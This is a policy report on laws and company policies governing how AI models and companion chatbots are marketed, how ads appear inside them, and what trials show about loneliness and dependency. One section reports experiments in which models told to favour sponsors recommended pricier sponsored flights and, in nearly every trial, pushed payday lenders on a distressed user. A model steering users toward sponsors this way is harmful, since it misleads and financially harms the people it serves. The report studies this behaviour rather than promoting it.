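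In 2026 California's legislature also passed Senate Bill 903, which resembled the Illinois law. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that the bill would have stopped companies from offering psychotherapy through companion chatbots, including by claiming that a chatbot "is a therapist or provides therapy". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but signed a narrower bill, AB 1979, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). AB 1979 does not govern advertising, but it prevents healthcare providers from letting AI independently perform clinical work that state law reserves for licensed professionals.

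At least eight states, including Utah, Tennessee and Maine, now have laws devoted to mental health chatbots. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) add in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* that several broader chatbot laws contain similar limits. Colorado's law also covers claims to be a dietitian or an attorney.

These laws have already changed how companies sell their products. The therapy app Ash stopped accepting users in Illinois, and the company Earkick changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". A new description protects people who would have mistaken the chatbot for a qualified counsellor, but it does little for someone in a crisis who talks to the same software. Conversely, under the rules on intended use, a new medical slogan can bring unchanged software under medical regulation.

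### Federal Trade Commission cases

The FTC has used existing law to act against exaggerated AI claims. DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer", but the agency alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and an order finalized in February 2025 requires it to have evidence before claiming that its service performs as well as a professional.

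Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In 2025, the FTC alleged that the tool was right only 53% of the time on general text. Workado had developed it mainly for academic writing. This kind of claim is easy to police because an investigator can test the tool and compare the result with the advertised figure, whereas no similar test could show whether an AI companion "cares".

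A false claim can also help lead to limits on who may use a product. In 2024 the anonymous messaging app NGL settled a case in which the FTC and Los Angeles prosecutors alleged, among other things, that it had falsely promised that AI would filter out bullying. NGL paid $5 million and agreed to stop offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18.

The FTC has become more cautious about acting against anything other than a company's marketing claims. In 2024 it acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, though honest customers could also use it to write real ones. The FTC cancelled the order in December 2025 because it concluded that the complaint had not established a violation. A company that overstates what its assistant can do therefore runs a greater risk of FTC action than one whose assistant someone might misuse.

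In September 2025 the FTC also opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they protect children. This kind of inquiry cannot impose penalties, but it could produce the evidence of injury needed for a case over manipulative farewells.

### State rules on minors

Tobey and colleagues counted 12 states with companion chatbot laws by September 2026. Most require companies to take reasonable measures to prevent certain chatbot behaviour with children, such as offering points or rewards to keep them talking. Lawyers would usually call the limit on rewards a design rule because it applies inside the product, but it also limits inducements, and its purpose is similar to that of a ban on bonus bets.

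A stricter New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, prohibits a dozen "unsafe" features for users under 18. According to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026), chatbots may not claim to have human emotions, say they have a personal or romantic relationship with a child, or ask unprompted questions about the child's feelings. Companies must verify users' ages and offer at least one method that does not depend solely on government identification. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation.

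The bill became stricter on flattery as it advanced. The version introduced in January, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), covered flattery only where a chatbot put it ahead of the user's safety. The version that passed covers outputs that "engage in flattery or sycophancy", according to the law firm Fox Rothschild. Under that wording, a cautious company could decide that its chatbot should not call a 15-year-old's poem wonderful, though a teacher might.

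Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a research group, told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (*New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The criticism is fair, because vague wording makes the law harder to obey. It may also make the law easier to challenge under the First Amendment, since several of the prohibited features consist only of words.

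California's first companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. Besides its mandatory reminders, it requires a plan for responding to suicidal users and measures against sexual content for minors. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Governor Newsom signed the law in 2025 but vetoed a stricter bill the same year. That bill would have barred companies from offering minors any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in certain other harmful behaviour.

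Newsom had promised to return to the subject, and on 10 September 2026 he signed Senate Bill 1119. It is called Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself in 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that operators must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must assess the risks before releasing a chatbot, publish a safety policy and submit to independent audits. The law defines the chatbots it covers by what they can do, not by how their makers advertise them, so it probably covers some general assistants.

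The law also sets default limits on how long children can chat. The version that the Assembly committee examined in July set them at one hour per conversation and two hours a day, the same daily limit that Meta accepted for teenagers. That version also required companies to stop chatbots from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needed to return often, or asking for gifts or other spending. Its flattery rule was narrower than New York's, covering praise only if the main purpose or effect was to increase engagement and the praise was likely to undermine the child's ability to choose. Under that wording, a chatbot could probably call the poem wonderful, but it might break the rule if it told the child that nobody else understands the poem, so they should stay and write another.

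OpenAI supported the law, according to Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026). Business groups had opposed an earlier version as too burdensome, and one argued that it would impose disproportionate costs on start-ups. Both positions make sense, since a company with more than a billion users can spread the cost of an audit over far more users than a new competitor can. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), none of the other bills in its review created a new right of this kind.

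| Rule | Status | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | Design, including notices |
| California SB 1119 | Takes effect in January 2027, with most duties from July | Design, with age checks that control access |
| New York's October 2026 law | Takes effect in January 2027 | Design, with age checks |
| Washington's list of manipulative techniques | Takes effect in January 2027 | Design, including some sales messages |
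| Connecticut's companion chatbot law | Takes effect in 2027 | Access, if certain harmful conversations are foreseeable |
| California's moratorium on chatbot toys | Signed in September 2026, for four years | Access |

Connecticut's law is the closest to the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025. It bars companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably hold certain harmful conversations. Since language models are hard to predict, a careful lawyer might advise a company to exclude minors altogether. California's moratorium covers AI chatbot toys for children under 16, according to the local news site DanvilleSanRamon.

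The British government also plans to restrict children's access to chatbots that offer romantic role-play. The Online Safety Act, as Parliament passed it in 2023, covered chatbots that search the web or let users share what they generate, but left out many that only hold private conversations. A rule aimed at romantic role-play would not restrict homework help, but it would give companies a reason to dispute how their products are classified, because a general assistant can play a boyfriend if a user asks.

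### When a supply ban makes an advertisement illegal

The First Amendment does not protect offers to make illegal sales, so a ban on supplying a product to minors can also limit its advertising. The toy moratorium is the clearest example. While it lasts, California could stop a company from advertising a talking AI bear for young children, even to their parents.

New York's law has a more limited effect because it bans features instead of whole products. An advertisement offering a 15-year-old an AI girlfriend would promise something the company could not legally provide. An advertisement for the same chatbot as a maths tutor would propose a lawful transaction if the company had removed the banned features for children.

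Most other state laws restrict advertising even less. California lets companies that meet its safety rules supply companion chatbots to children, so they can also advertise them to children, subject to the ordinary rules on deception. A company's own age limit does not change the law. Character.AI has barred under-18s from its chatbots, but breaking that policy does not make a transaction illegal. An advertisement inviting teenagers to join would probably still mislead them.

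Even a complete ban on supplying the product to minors would not affect most advertising to adults, because adults could still legally use it, just as they could buy the cigars in the Massachusetts case.

### Federal bills

Some bills in Congress would limit children's access to AI companions. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require them to verify users' ages. The CHAT Act, which Senator Jon Husted introduced a month earlier, would let minors use companion chatbots only with a parent's consent. If either passed, advertisements would have to reflect the new limits, but neither bill is mainly about advertising.

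The Kids Online Safety Act would require platforms to let minors control features that encourage longer use, including notifications and rewards for time spent. The Senate passed an earlier version by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not, and senators reintroduced the bill in 2025. Its definition of covered services is aimed at social media, games and messaging, so it might not cover a stand-alone assistant. State chatbot laws that limit points and rewards address such features in chatbots more directly.

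None of the three bills was law in late October 2026, when LaCasse described the states as acting "in lieu of federal action". They will lapse unless Congress passes them by 3 January 2027. In *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Levy (2026) reports that President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, although governors acknowledge that the federal government could do more than they can.

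### Unfair practices and manipulation in the European Union

The EU's main law on marketing to consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. It bans misleading and aggressive practices before, during and after a sale, so it governs advertising and parts of a product's design. Companies must also consider groups they can expect to be especially vulnerable, such as children. The directive bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something or to persuade their parents to buy it. An advertisement telling children to ask their parents for a chatbot subscription would break this rule even if its claims about the chatbot were true.

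A regulator could also use the directive against manipulative farewells. A practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic decisions. In its 2021 guidance, the European Commission counted a decision to continue using a service, such as scrolling through a feed, as an economic decision. Unlike the FTC in an unfairness case, the regulator would not have to prove a substantial injury. The directive is therefore much better suited than American law to a message that takes up ten minutes of an adult's time, though a court might still doubt that mild guilt materially distorts an ordinary person's choice.

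The EU's AI Act has a narrower ban on manipulation, which has applied since February 2025. A company may not supply an AI system that uses deliberately manipulative or deceptive techniques that seriously impair people's ability to make informed decisions and cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities linked to age, disability or social and economic circumstances. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act governs design and supply, and according to its preamble, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation.

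The requirement of significant harm probably excludes most goodbye messages. A chatbot that guilted a lonely adult into chatting for a few more minutes would not meet it, but one that repeatedly persuaded a suicidal teenager to keep talking instead of seeking help might.

European authorities can also use privacy law to control access to AI assistants. In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million for data protection failings that included inadequate age checks to keep children out.

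### Advertising watchdogs and company promises

Advertising watchdogs have treated AI claims much like claims about any other product. In the United States, many early disputes have gone to the National Advertising Division, an industry-run body that reviews advertisements and recommends changes. It cannot fine companies, but it can refer them to the FTC if they refuse to take part. In April 2025 it reviewed Apple's use of "Available Now" for AI features, some of which had not yet been released. It recommended that Apple change or drop the claim, and Apple agreed to follow its recommendations.

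Two months later the same body examined Microsoft's claim that between 67% and 75% of Copilot users said they were more productive. The survey showed that users felt more productive, but not that they got more done. The division recommended that Microsoft drop the claim or explain its basis. Advertisers can easily produce this kind of evidence for an assistant, because users who enjoy a product tend to report that it helps them. In Britain, the ASA also requires advertisers to hold evidence for factual claims, including claims about AI.

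Companies have made their own changes to protect children, often after lawsuits. Besides Character.AI's age limit, the California committee lists parental controls at OpenAI, Meta and Snap, stricter content rules for teenagers at Google, and a children's mode for xAI's Grok. These measures affect access or design, but none limits where a company advertises or what offers it makes. A company can withdraw them when a competitor gains users by being less strict, as the American distillers abandoned their promise not to advertise on television.

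In early 2026, OpenAI tried to turn some of these protections into law by joining Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, in proposing a California ballot measure on chatbots. They dropped the measure after other child-safety groups objected to its contents and the process, but the legislature used the measure's framework when drafting Adam's Law. Tobey and colleagues report that Common Sense Media, the Better Business Bureau and the Partnership on AI are now developing voluntary standards to complement the new laws.

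## Advertising shown inside AI assistants

AI companies write most of the rules for ads in their assistants because few laws cover these ads yet. A company can change its rules at any time. OpenAI published its advertising policy in March 2026 and had revised it seven times by the end of November.

### From search results to ChatGPT

Advertising reached AI assistants through search engines. In May 2025 Google extended it to the desktop version of AI Overviews, the written summaries that appear with its search results. It later added advertisements to AI Mode, a version of Google Search in which people can ask follow-up questions. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reported that Google was expanding these advertisements to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and showing them after follow-up questions in the United States. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI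 Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question*, reported that American advertisers cannot opt out. Google is also preparing to put advertisements in Gemini, its stand-alone assistant, and plans to use conversations to detect when someone wants to buy something, according to Adegbola's *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (2026).

In December 2025, OpenAI turned off app suggestions in ChatGPT that looked like advertisements, TechCrunch reported. On 9 February 2026, it began showing actual advertisements to logged-in American adults on the free plan and on Go, its cheapest subscription. By 11 August, it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. Users can avoid the advertisements by paying for a more expensive plan, or by staying on the free plan and accepting fewer messages a day.

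### How OpenAI chooses and labels an advertisement

ChatGPT shows advertisements below its answers, with the advertiser's name and a "sponsored" label. OpenAI says the advertisements do not influence the answers. It forbids advertisers from imitating ChatGPT's appearance or voice.

OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, a guide for advertisers, explains how the company chooses which advertisement to show. Advertisers describe the conversations in which their product might be relevant and state the most they will pay per click or per thousand views. OpenAI then compares the advertisements with the current conversation and, if the user has left personalisation on, with information from elsewhere in the user's account. It chooses between them through a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction".

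Suppose someone asks ChatGPT to plan a camping trip. A tent shop bids $3 a click and has a relevance score of 0.9, while a car rental company bids $4 and scores 0.5. Multiplying each bid by its score gives 2.7 for the tent shop and 2.0 for the rental company, so the tent shop wins despite its lower bid. In the standard version of this auction, the winner pays the lowest price that would still have won. Here that is 2.0 divided by 0.9, or about $2.22.

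This arrangement usually serves the user, who would rather see an ad for a tent than for an irrelevant car. But a payday loan is also highly relevant to someone who cannot pay the rent, as is a betting offer to someone who keeps asking about odds. An auction that rewards relevance cannot protect these people, so the company needs separate rules to exclude certain advertisers and conversations.

Under OpenAI's European privacy policy, personalised advertisements draw on past chats and require the user's consent. Users who turn personalisation off see generic advertisements, which still draw on the current chat, the user's location, the time of day and the type of device, as Cornelißen (2026) explains in *ChatGPT-Werbung*.

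Advertisements are common when people discuss shopping and rare otherwise. SE Ranking, which sells software that tracks these advertisements, ran 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States in July 2026 and received an advertisement for 26% of them. By its measure, 14% of the advertisements were no more closely related to the user's prompt than to a random one, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (2026). SE Ranking did not publish the prompts.

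Academic researchers found far fewer advertisements. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts with different incomes and racial backgrounds, held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT, and collected 3,602 advertisements, about one for every 35 conversations. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts representing poorer people were more likely to receive advertisements. The odds of receiving one fell by about 2% for each additional $1,000 of household income, so an account with $50,000 more would have had little more than a third of the odds. The researchers could not tell why. OpenAI might not have used income at all, since advertisers may have bid more for the kinds of conversations the poorer accounts held.

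### What each company allows

Most companies that sell advertising in their assistants also sell it elsewhere, and they apply their general advertising rules to both. OpenAI, which had no existing advertising business, has stricter rules on alcohol and gambling than those companies do.

| Company | Advertising in the assistant | Under-18s | Health | Alcohol, gambling and tobacco advertisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
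| OpenAI | Below ChatGPT's answers on the free and Go plans | No advertisements if the company knows or predicts that the user is under 18 | None in sensitive personal conversations. Some approved US advertisers | All banned |
| Google | Above, below and sometimes within AI Overviews, and in AI Mode | No targeting by age, gender or interests | No targeting by medical condition. Limits on drug advertising vary by country | Tobacco banned. Alcohol and gambling allowed in some countries, with conditions |
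| Microsoft | Below Copilot's answers | No personalised advertising to users it knows are under 18 | Limits on medicines and pharmacies vary by country | Tobacco banned. Alcohol and gambling allowed in some countries, with conditions |
| Meta | No paid placement announced in Meta AI by May 2026, but chats help select advertisements on Facebook and Instagram | Targeting by age and location only | The company says it does not use chats about health to select advertisements | Tobacco banned. Alcohol limited to adults, and gambling requires permission |
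| Anthropic | None in Claude | None | None | None |

In *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, Qiu and Mei (2026) compared the commercial features that companies had documented by May 2026. Microsoft uses the whole conversation to choose an advertisement and introduces it with a sentence explaining the connection. Perplexity, an AI search company, sells products directly through its assistant but says that advertisers cannot pay to appear in its product listings. Anthropic promises that advertisers will not influence Claude's answers and that Claude will not promote products nobody asked about.

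OpenAI's *Ad policies* restrict both who can advertise and which conversations can carry advertisements. For example, brewers cannot advertise at all, and no company can advertise below a conversation about betting. The policies also bar advertisements from conversations that reveal grief, loneliness, serious financial hardship or an unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT. This is one of the few places where an AI company has stated in writing that users may become dependent on its product, and that it should not make money from advertising in conversations that reveal this.

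A company can loosen a promise about advertising quickly and without anyone's permission, as OpenAI did with health. When it launched advertising in February, it said that advertisements would not appear near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". In April it stopped automatically excluding conversations that involved medical, legal or financial advice. It now considers American advertisers in categories such as dental services, health insurance, supplements and medical tests case by case. There are good reasons for the change, because someone comparing toothbrushes is discussing health but is hardly vulnerable.

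Some of the bans have gaps that have already appeared under older laws. OpenAI defines an alcoholic drink as one above 0.5% alcohol, so a brewer might be able to advertise an alcohol-free beer with the same name as its ordinary one. Norway's law forbids such advertising. OpenAI also lets casinos advertise hotel rooms and shows, as long as gambling is not the focus. OpenAI's *Commerce policies* separately govern the products that merchants list in ChatGPT's shopping features.

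OpenAI also refuses advertisements from governments, including public service announcements, so a health department could not pay to tell ChatGPT users how to stop smoking. Unlike American television in the 1960s, ChatGPT carries no cigarette advertisements for such a message to counter, but the message would still help smokers who are looking for help.

Since September 2026, OpenAI's policy has expressly allowed it to refuse advertisements that conflict with its competitive position. OpenAI could therefore stop Google or Anthropic from advertising their assistants in ChatGPT.

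### Whether models favour a sponsor

An advertisement below an answer does not change the answer. A business that builds its own assistant on a language model can advertise more intrusively by telling the model whose products to recommend. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to such an instruction.

In the main experiment, each model acted as the assistant for a flight-booking site with three sponsoring airlines. A user wanted to fly to Mumbai and could choose between a sponsored flight for $1,200 to $1,500 and another with a similar schedule for $500 to $700. The team varied whether the user seemed rich or poor and whether the model reasoned before answering, and ran 100 trials of each combination. Most models recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight in more than half of their trials.

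*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on ten models that anyone can download and on two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model. The downloadable models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, ranging from 17% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini to 81% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B. The OpenAI models averaged 53%.

The researchers also tested what happened when users asked for a neutral comparison table before a recommendation. The rate fell from 47% to 1% for the downloadable models and from 53% to zero for the OpenAI ones. The table puts both prices side by side, which makes it hard for the model to recommend paying twice as much for the same journey. Anyone could make the request in about thirty tokens, or a sentence or two, but people would have to suspect a bias before they thought of asking.

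In another, more worrying experiment, the models had instructions to promote three payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the downloadable models did so in 958 of 1,000. A neutral comparison table would be little help here, because every option in it would still be a payday lender.

These results show what a model will do when a business asks, but they don't measure what ChatGPT does when it displays an advertisement. OpenAI says its ads don't influence answers, and its rules keep ads out of conversations about serious financial hardship. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o are also several generations old, and newer models may refuse more often. Scoring errors can also distort the results. In Maier and colleagues' first attempt, the program that scored the answers ran out of space and returned a sponsored rate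 of 4.7%, when the original study implied about 65%. They fixed the error, which could have wrongly suggested that models resist sponsors.

### Whether people notice

People are not good at spotting advertising inside a chatbot's answer. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), 179 people used a chatbot that, for some of them, included personalised product recommendations in its replies. Participants struggled to recognise the advertising and tended to prefer the replies that contained it. Some missed it even when the chatbot disclosed it. The study was small and the participants were not spending their own money, so it cannot show how many would have bought the products.

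Qin and colleagues (2026) found that people trusted an AI less when it labelled a product they had asked for as advertising, because it seemed less neutral. In a separate survey of 1,000 American users of AI assistants, 27% said that advertising would make them less willing to use personalised features. A company that discloses its advertising may therefore lose trust that a company hiding it would keep, which is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory for everyone.

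An advertising label works best when it marks a single item, such as a box showing a tent. Qiu and Mei distinguish this kind of advertising from subtler influence, in which a company pays for a model to describe a whole product category favourably, steer the user towards an action, or change the user's tastes over many conversations. They propose measuring influence by comparing what the model recommends with and without the commercial instruction. If an assistant would normally suggest a certain hotel in 20% of relevant conversations but suggests it in 35% after the hotel pays, the payment has raised the rate by 15 percentage points. An outsider who sees only the answers cannot make this comparison, so a regulator would need access to the company's system.

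### Bills and laws on advertising by chatbots

In 2026 US Senator Edward Markey questioned seven large AI companies about their advertising safeguards. In March he introduced the Youth AI Privacy Act, which would ban chatbots from advertising to minors. The bill would change little at OpenAI, which already tries not to show ads to under-18s, but it would prevent OpenAI from dropping that policy if it needed more money. It would also apply to competitors that show ads to teenagers and limit only how those ads are targeted.

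The ban would have to survive the Central Hudson test, since most of the products a chatbot might advertise to a 16-year-old are legal for 16-year-olds to buy. A court might ask why Congress had banned advertisements for school bags if its concern was manipulation. Congress could answer that teenagers confide in chatbots but not in magazines, but it would need evidence that this makes the advertising harmful.

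The People First Chatbot Bill is a model law that consumer and privacy groups have offered to state legislatures. It would restrict companies' use of chat logs for targeted advertising, whatever the user's age. It has no legal force unless a state passes a version of it.

Utah's law is already in force, but it covers only chatbots that people could reasonably expect to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. OpenAI's ad auction would be illegal in such a chatbot because it matches advertisements to what the user has typed. The law does let a chatbot recommend seeing a licensed therapist, and it can name a specific one.

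A general assistant probably falls outside Utah's definition, although many people discuss their mental health with one. OpenAI's rule against advertising in conversations about significant mental distress is stricter in one respect, because it excludes all advertisements, while Utah would allow a labelled one unrelated to what the user said. But OpenAI alone enforces its rule, whereas Utah can fine companies that break its law.

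### The dispute over targeted advertising

The public-health case for limits rests on the personal information people share with assistants. Television betting advertisements reach problem gamblers along with everyone else, but an assistant could identify them individually, because people tell it that they have lost their savings and want to win them back. Research suggests that ordinary advertising can prompt some people to bet and encourage some teenagers to drink. Nobody has yet measured whether advertising in a chatbot does so more effectively. However, in a randomised trial of debates cited by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4 was considerably more persuasive than human opponents when it had personal information about the person it was debating. The debates were not about products, so the result is only suggestive.

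Private conversations also make it hard for outsiders to check the company's advertising. Lurie and colleagues had to hold more than 127,000 conversations to collect a few thousand advertisements. OpenAI reviews advertisements mainly with automated systems, and it admits that some will break its rules. A law could require companies to publish every advertisement they run and the kinds of conversation in which it appeared. Researchers could then look for gambling promotions without creating fake users.

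The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, has long opposed bans on targeted advertising. It argues that targeting pays for free services, and that without it people would see less relevant advertisements or have to pay. It says small businesses would suffer most, because a shop that sells left-handed guitars, for example, cannot afford to advertise to everyone. It also argues that targeting need not invade privacy, since a platform can match advertisements to users without telling advertisers who they are. OpenAI works this way, giving advertisers only totals, such as views and clicks.

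These are strong arguments against banning all targeting, since a guitar shop that could not reach people discussing guitars would probably not advertise in an assistant at all. The arguments are weaker against a ban on using old conversations, because the shop could still advertise when someone asked about guitars. The privacy argument also covers only part of the concern, because a loan advertisement shown to a person in debt at a vulnerable moment can do the same harm whether or not the lender knows their name.

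### What a cap on advertising does to cheaper plans

Economic theory gives some support to the argument that advertising pays for free services. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) models a single AI company that sells several plans and sets the quality, amount of advertising and price of each. It then examines the effects of a government cap on the amount of advertising.

The model assumes that advertising makes answers less useful, either because sponsors distort them or because users hold back information. It also assumes that better answers make advertising more valuable, because the company learns more about what the user wants. A cap therefore makes answers more useful at any given level of quality, but it also reduces what the company earns from providing good answers to people who pay little or nothing, so the company may spend less on those answers.

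Users in the model differ in how much they value quality, from 0 to 1. Call this value *θ*. The amount of advertising, *α*, also runs from 0 to 1. For users in the lower half, the company shows as much advertising as the cap allows and supplies this much quality:

*q* = (2*θ* − 1)(1 − *δα*) + *λα*, or zero if the result is negative.

Here *δ* is the share of an answer's usefulness that maximum advertising destroys, and *λ* is the extra advertising income from each unit of quality. The term 2*θ* − 1 reflects the risk that premium subscribers would switch to a cheap plan if it were good. It is negative for users with *θ* below 0.5, so without advertising the company would give them nothing useful.

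In this example, a user has a *θ* of 0.3, *δ* is 0.9 and *λ* is 0.5. The last column shows the model's results for all users together, after subtracting what they pay.

| Limit on advertising | Quality the company supplies to this user | Share left after advertising | Quality this user experiences | Net benefit to all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (*α* = 1) | 0.46 | 10% | 0.046 | 0.032 |
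| Moderate cap (*α* = 0.78) | 0.27 | 30% | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Complete ban (*α* = 0) | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0.042 |

Under the moderate cap, the company gives this user a worse assistant, but the user benefits more from it because less advertising interferes. If the government lowered the cap below about 0.47, the company would stop offering this user any useful service. Users as a group do best under the moderate cap, with a net benefit about 55% higher than with no limit and 18% higher than under a ban.

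The ban is still better than no limit because it benefits premium subscribers. When advertising ruins the cheaper plans, premium subscribers have no good alternative, so the company can charge them more for the same service. Limiting advertising makes the cheaper plans more attractive, which forces the company to give premium subscribers a better deal, even if they never see an advertisement themselves.

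These results depend heavily on *δ*. A value of 0.9 means that maximum advertising destroys nine-tenths of an answer's usefulness, which is plausible if sponsors decide what the assistant recommends but not if they buy a labelled box underneath. If *δ* were only 0.3 and *λ* were 0.2, some users would receive no useful service even with unlimited advertising. Ji and colleagues show that in such cases a slightly tighter cap makes users worse off overall, because the people who were barely worth serving lose their service and this outweighs the improvement for everyone else.

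The model therefore gives little support for a cap that slightly reduces the number of separate, labelled advertisements, but more for limiting paid influence over the answers themselves. Unlike a cap, a rule that kept sponsors out of answers would reduce the damage each advertisement does without necessarily reducing how many the company could sell.

The model has only one company, so users cannot leave for a competitor. In reality, a ChatGPT user who is tired of advertisements can switch to Claude, and that option may discourage OpenAI from showing too many. The only harm from advertising in the model is worse answers, so a casino advertisement that leads a user to lose a month's wages counts the same as an advertisement for tents.

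The model therefore can't be used to decide whether assistants should carry advertisements for gambling or alcohol. OpenAI's experience is more informative. The company built a billion-dollar advertising business while refusing alcohol, tobacco and gambling advertisers and trying not to show ads to minors, so a law requiring the same of every company need not deprive people of a free assistant.

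## The case for and against wider limits on marketing AI assistants

A government could ban gambling advertisements inside ChatGPT without deciding whether ChatGPT itself does any harm. Limits on advertising for ChatGPT, or for a companion chatbot, depend on evidence that the product harms some users and that advertising increases how many are harmed. Researchers have started to study the harm, but the main trials do not test the effect of advertising.

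### What trials of general assistants have found

The most useful trial of ordinary use is *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). It randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to stop using AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, with a browser extension blocking 36 AI services. Most participants (84%) said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity.

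The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a change of that size would move someone of average loneliness to about the 46th percentile. The two-week group also saw more people in person. Some participants said they had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. The groups did not differ in mood, broader well-being or time spent working.

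The trial has some weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar results. Everyone in the trial had also said they would give up AI for $40 a week, so the trial probably missed the people most attached to AI.

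If the finding is right, it complicates the case for restricting only companion chatbots. ChatGPT may make people a little lonelier because people who can get help from software ask each other for less of it. Search engines and cookbooks probably have the same effect, and few people would restrict advertising for those.

A larger British experiment tested the effects of an assistant that acts like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted the internal activity of one of Meta's language models to create five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They assigned each of 2,028 adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

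At first, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But people who talked to the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and were more interested in having an AI companion in future. Their emotional and social health was no better than that of people who talked to the colder versions.

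Kirk and colleagues classified 23% of the four-week group as showing signs of dependency: they increasingly wanted the conversations but liked them less. They estimated that one extra person would show this pattern for every 23 who used a warmer version instead of a colder one. For people who also discussed emotional subjects, the figure was one in 11. This pattern is not a medical diagnosis, and most of these people may have forgotten the chatbot within a month. The four-week trial had no group that avoided AI, so it can show the effect of warmth but not of chatbot use itself.

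The experiment matters for general assistants because newer models behave more like friends, as Kirk and colleagues found when they tested 100 released between 2023 and 2025. In the experiment, people were most attached to a moderately warm version, and the warmest version put them off. The typical 2025 model was not much less warm than the moderate one.

Flattery from chatbots may also affect how people feel about each other. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants, including a three-week trial that compared flattering, neutral and challenging chatbots with no chatbot.

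An earlier four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users. Participants who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, according to *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026). But lonely people may use chatbots more to begin with, and *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) points out that this trial also had no group that abstained from using the chatbot.

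Assistants also have large practical benefits, though these sometimes come with drawbacks. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a trial with almost 1,000 management consultants who were learning data science. Those with an AI assistant did better on the tasks but were less able to answer technical questions about the skills they were meant to learn. Many people would accept learning less in exchange for help with a tax form, though perhaps not in a child's education.

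### Companion chatbots

The evidence on companion chatbots is more mixed. *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a paper for the European Policy Centre, cites an experiment in which people felt less lonely after a single 15-minute conversation with a chatbot. Whether this relief lasts is much less clear. In a trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), 183 people either talked to a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships.

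Some users report much larger effects. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, studied 16 young adults who were in romantic relationships with AI companions. Participants said the relationships had improved their well-being, taught them social skills and given them the confidence to wait for a partner who would treat them well. They also compared the relationship to a drug they could not quit, and said they had become less interested in dating people. A quarter made remarks suggesting that the companion might one day leave the digital world, perhaps to meet them in the afterlife. A study this small cannot show how common these experiences are, but it suggests that the same relationship can both help and harm a person.

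The evidence is better for chatbots built for therapy. Goutbeek reports that adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders improved significantly more with such chatbots than similar people on waiting lists. Doing better than a waiting list is easy, but many patients are left on one. These results may not apply to companion chatbots, which companies usually design for enjoyment rather than treatment.

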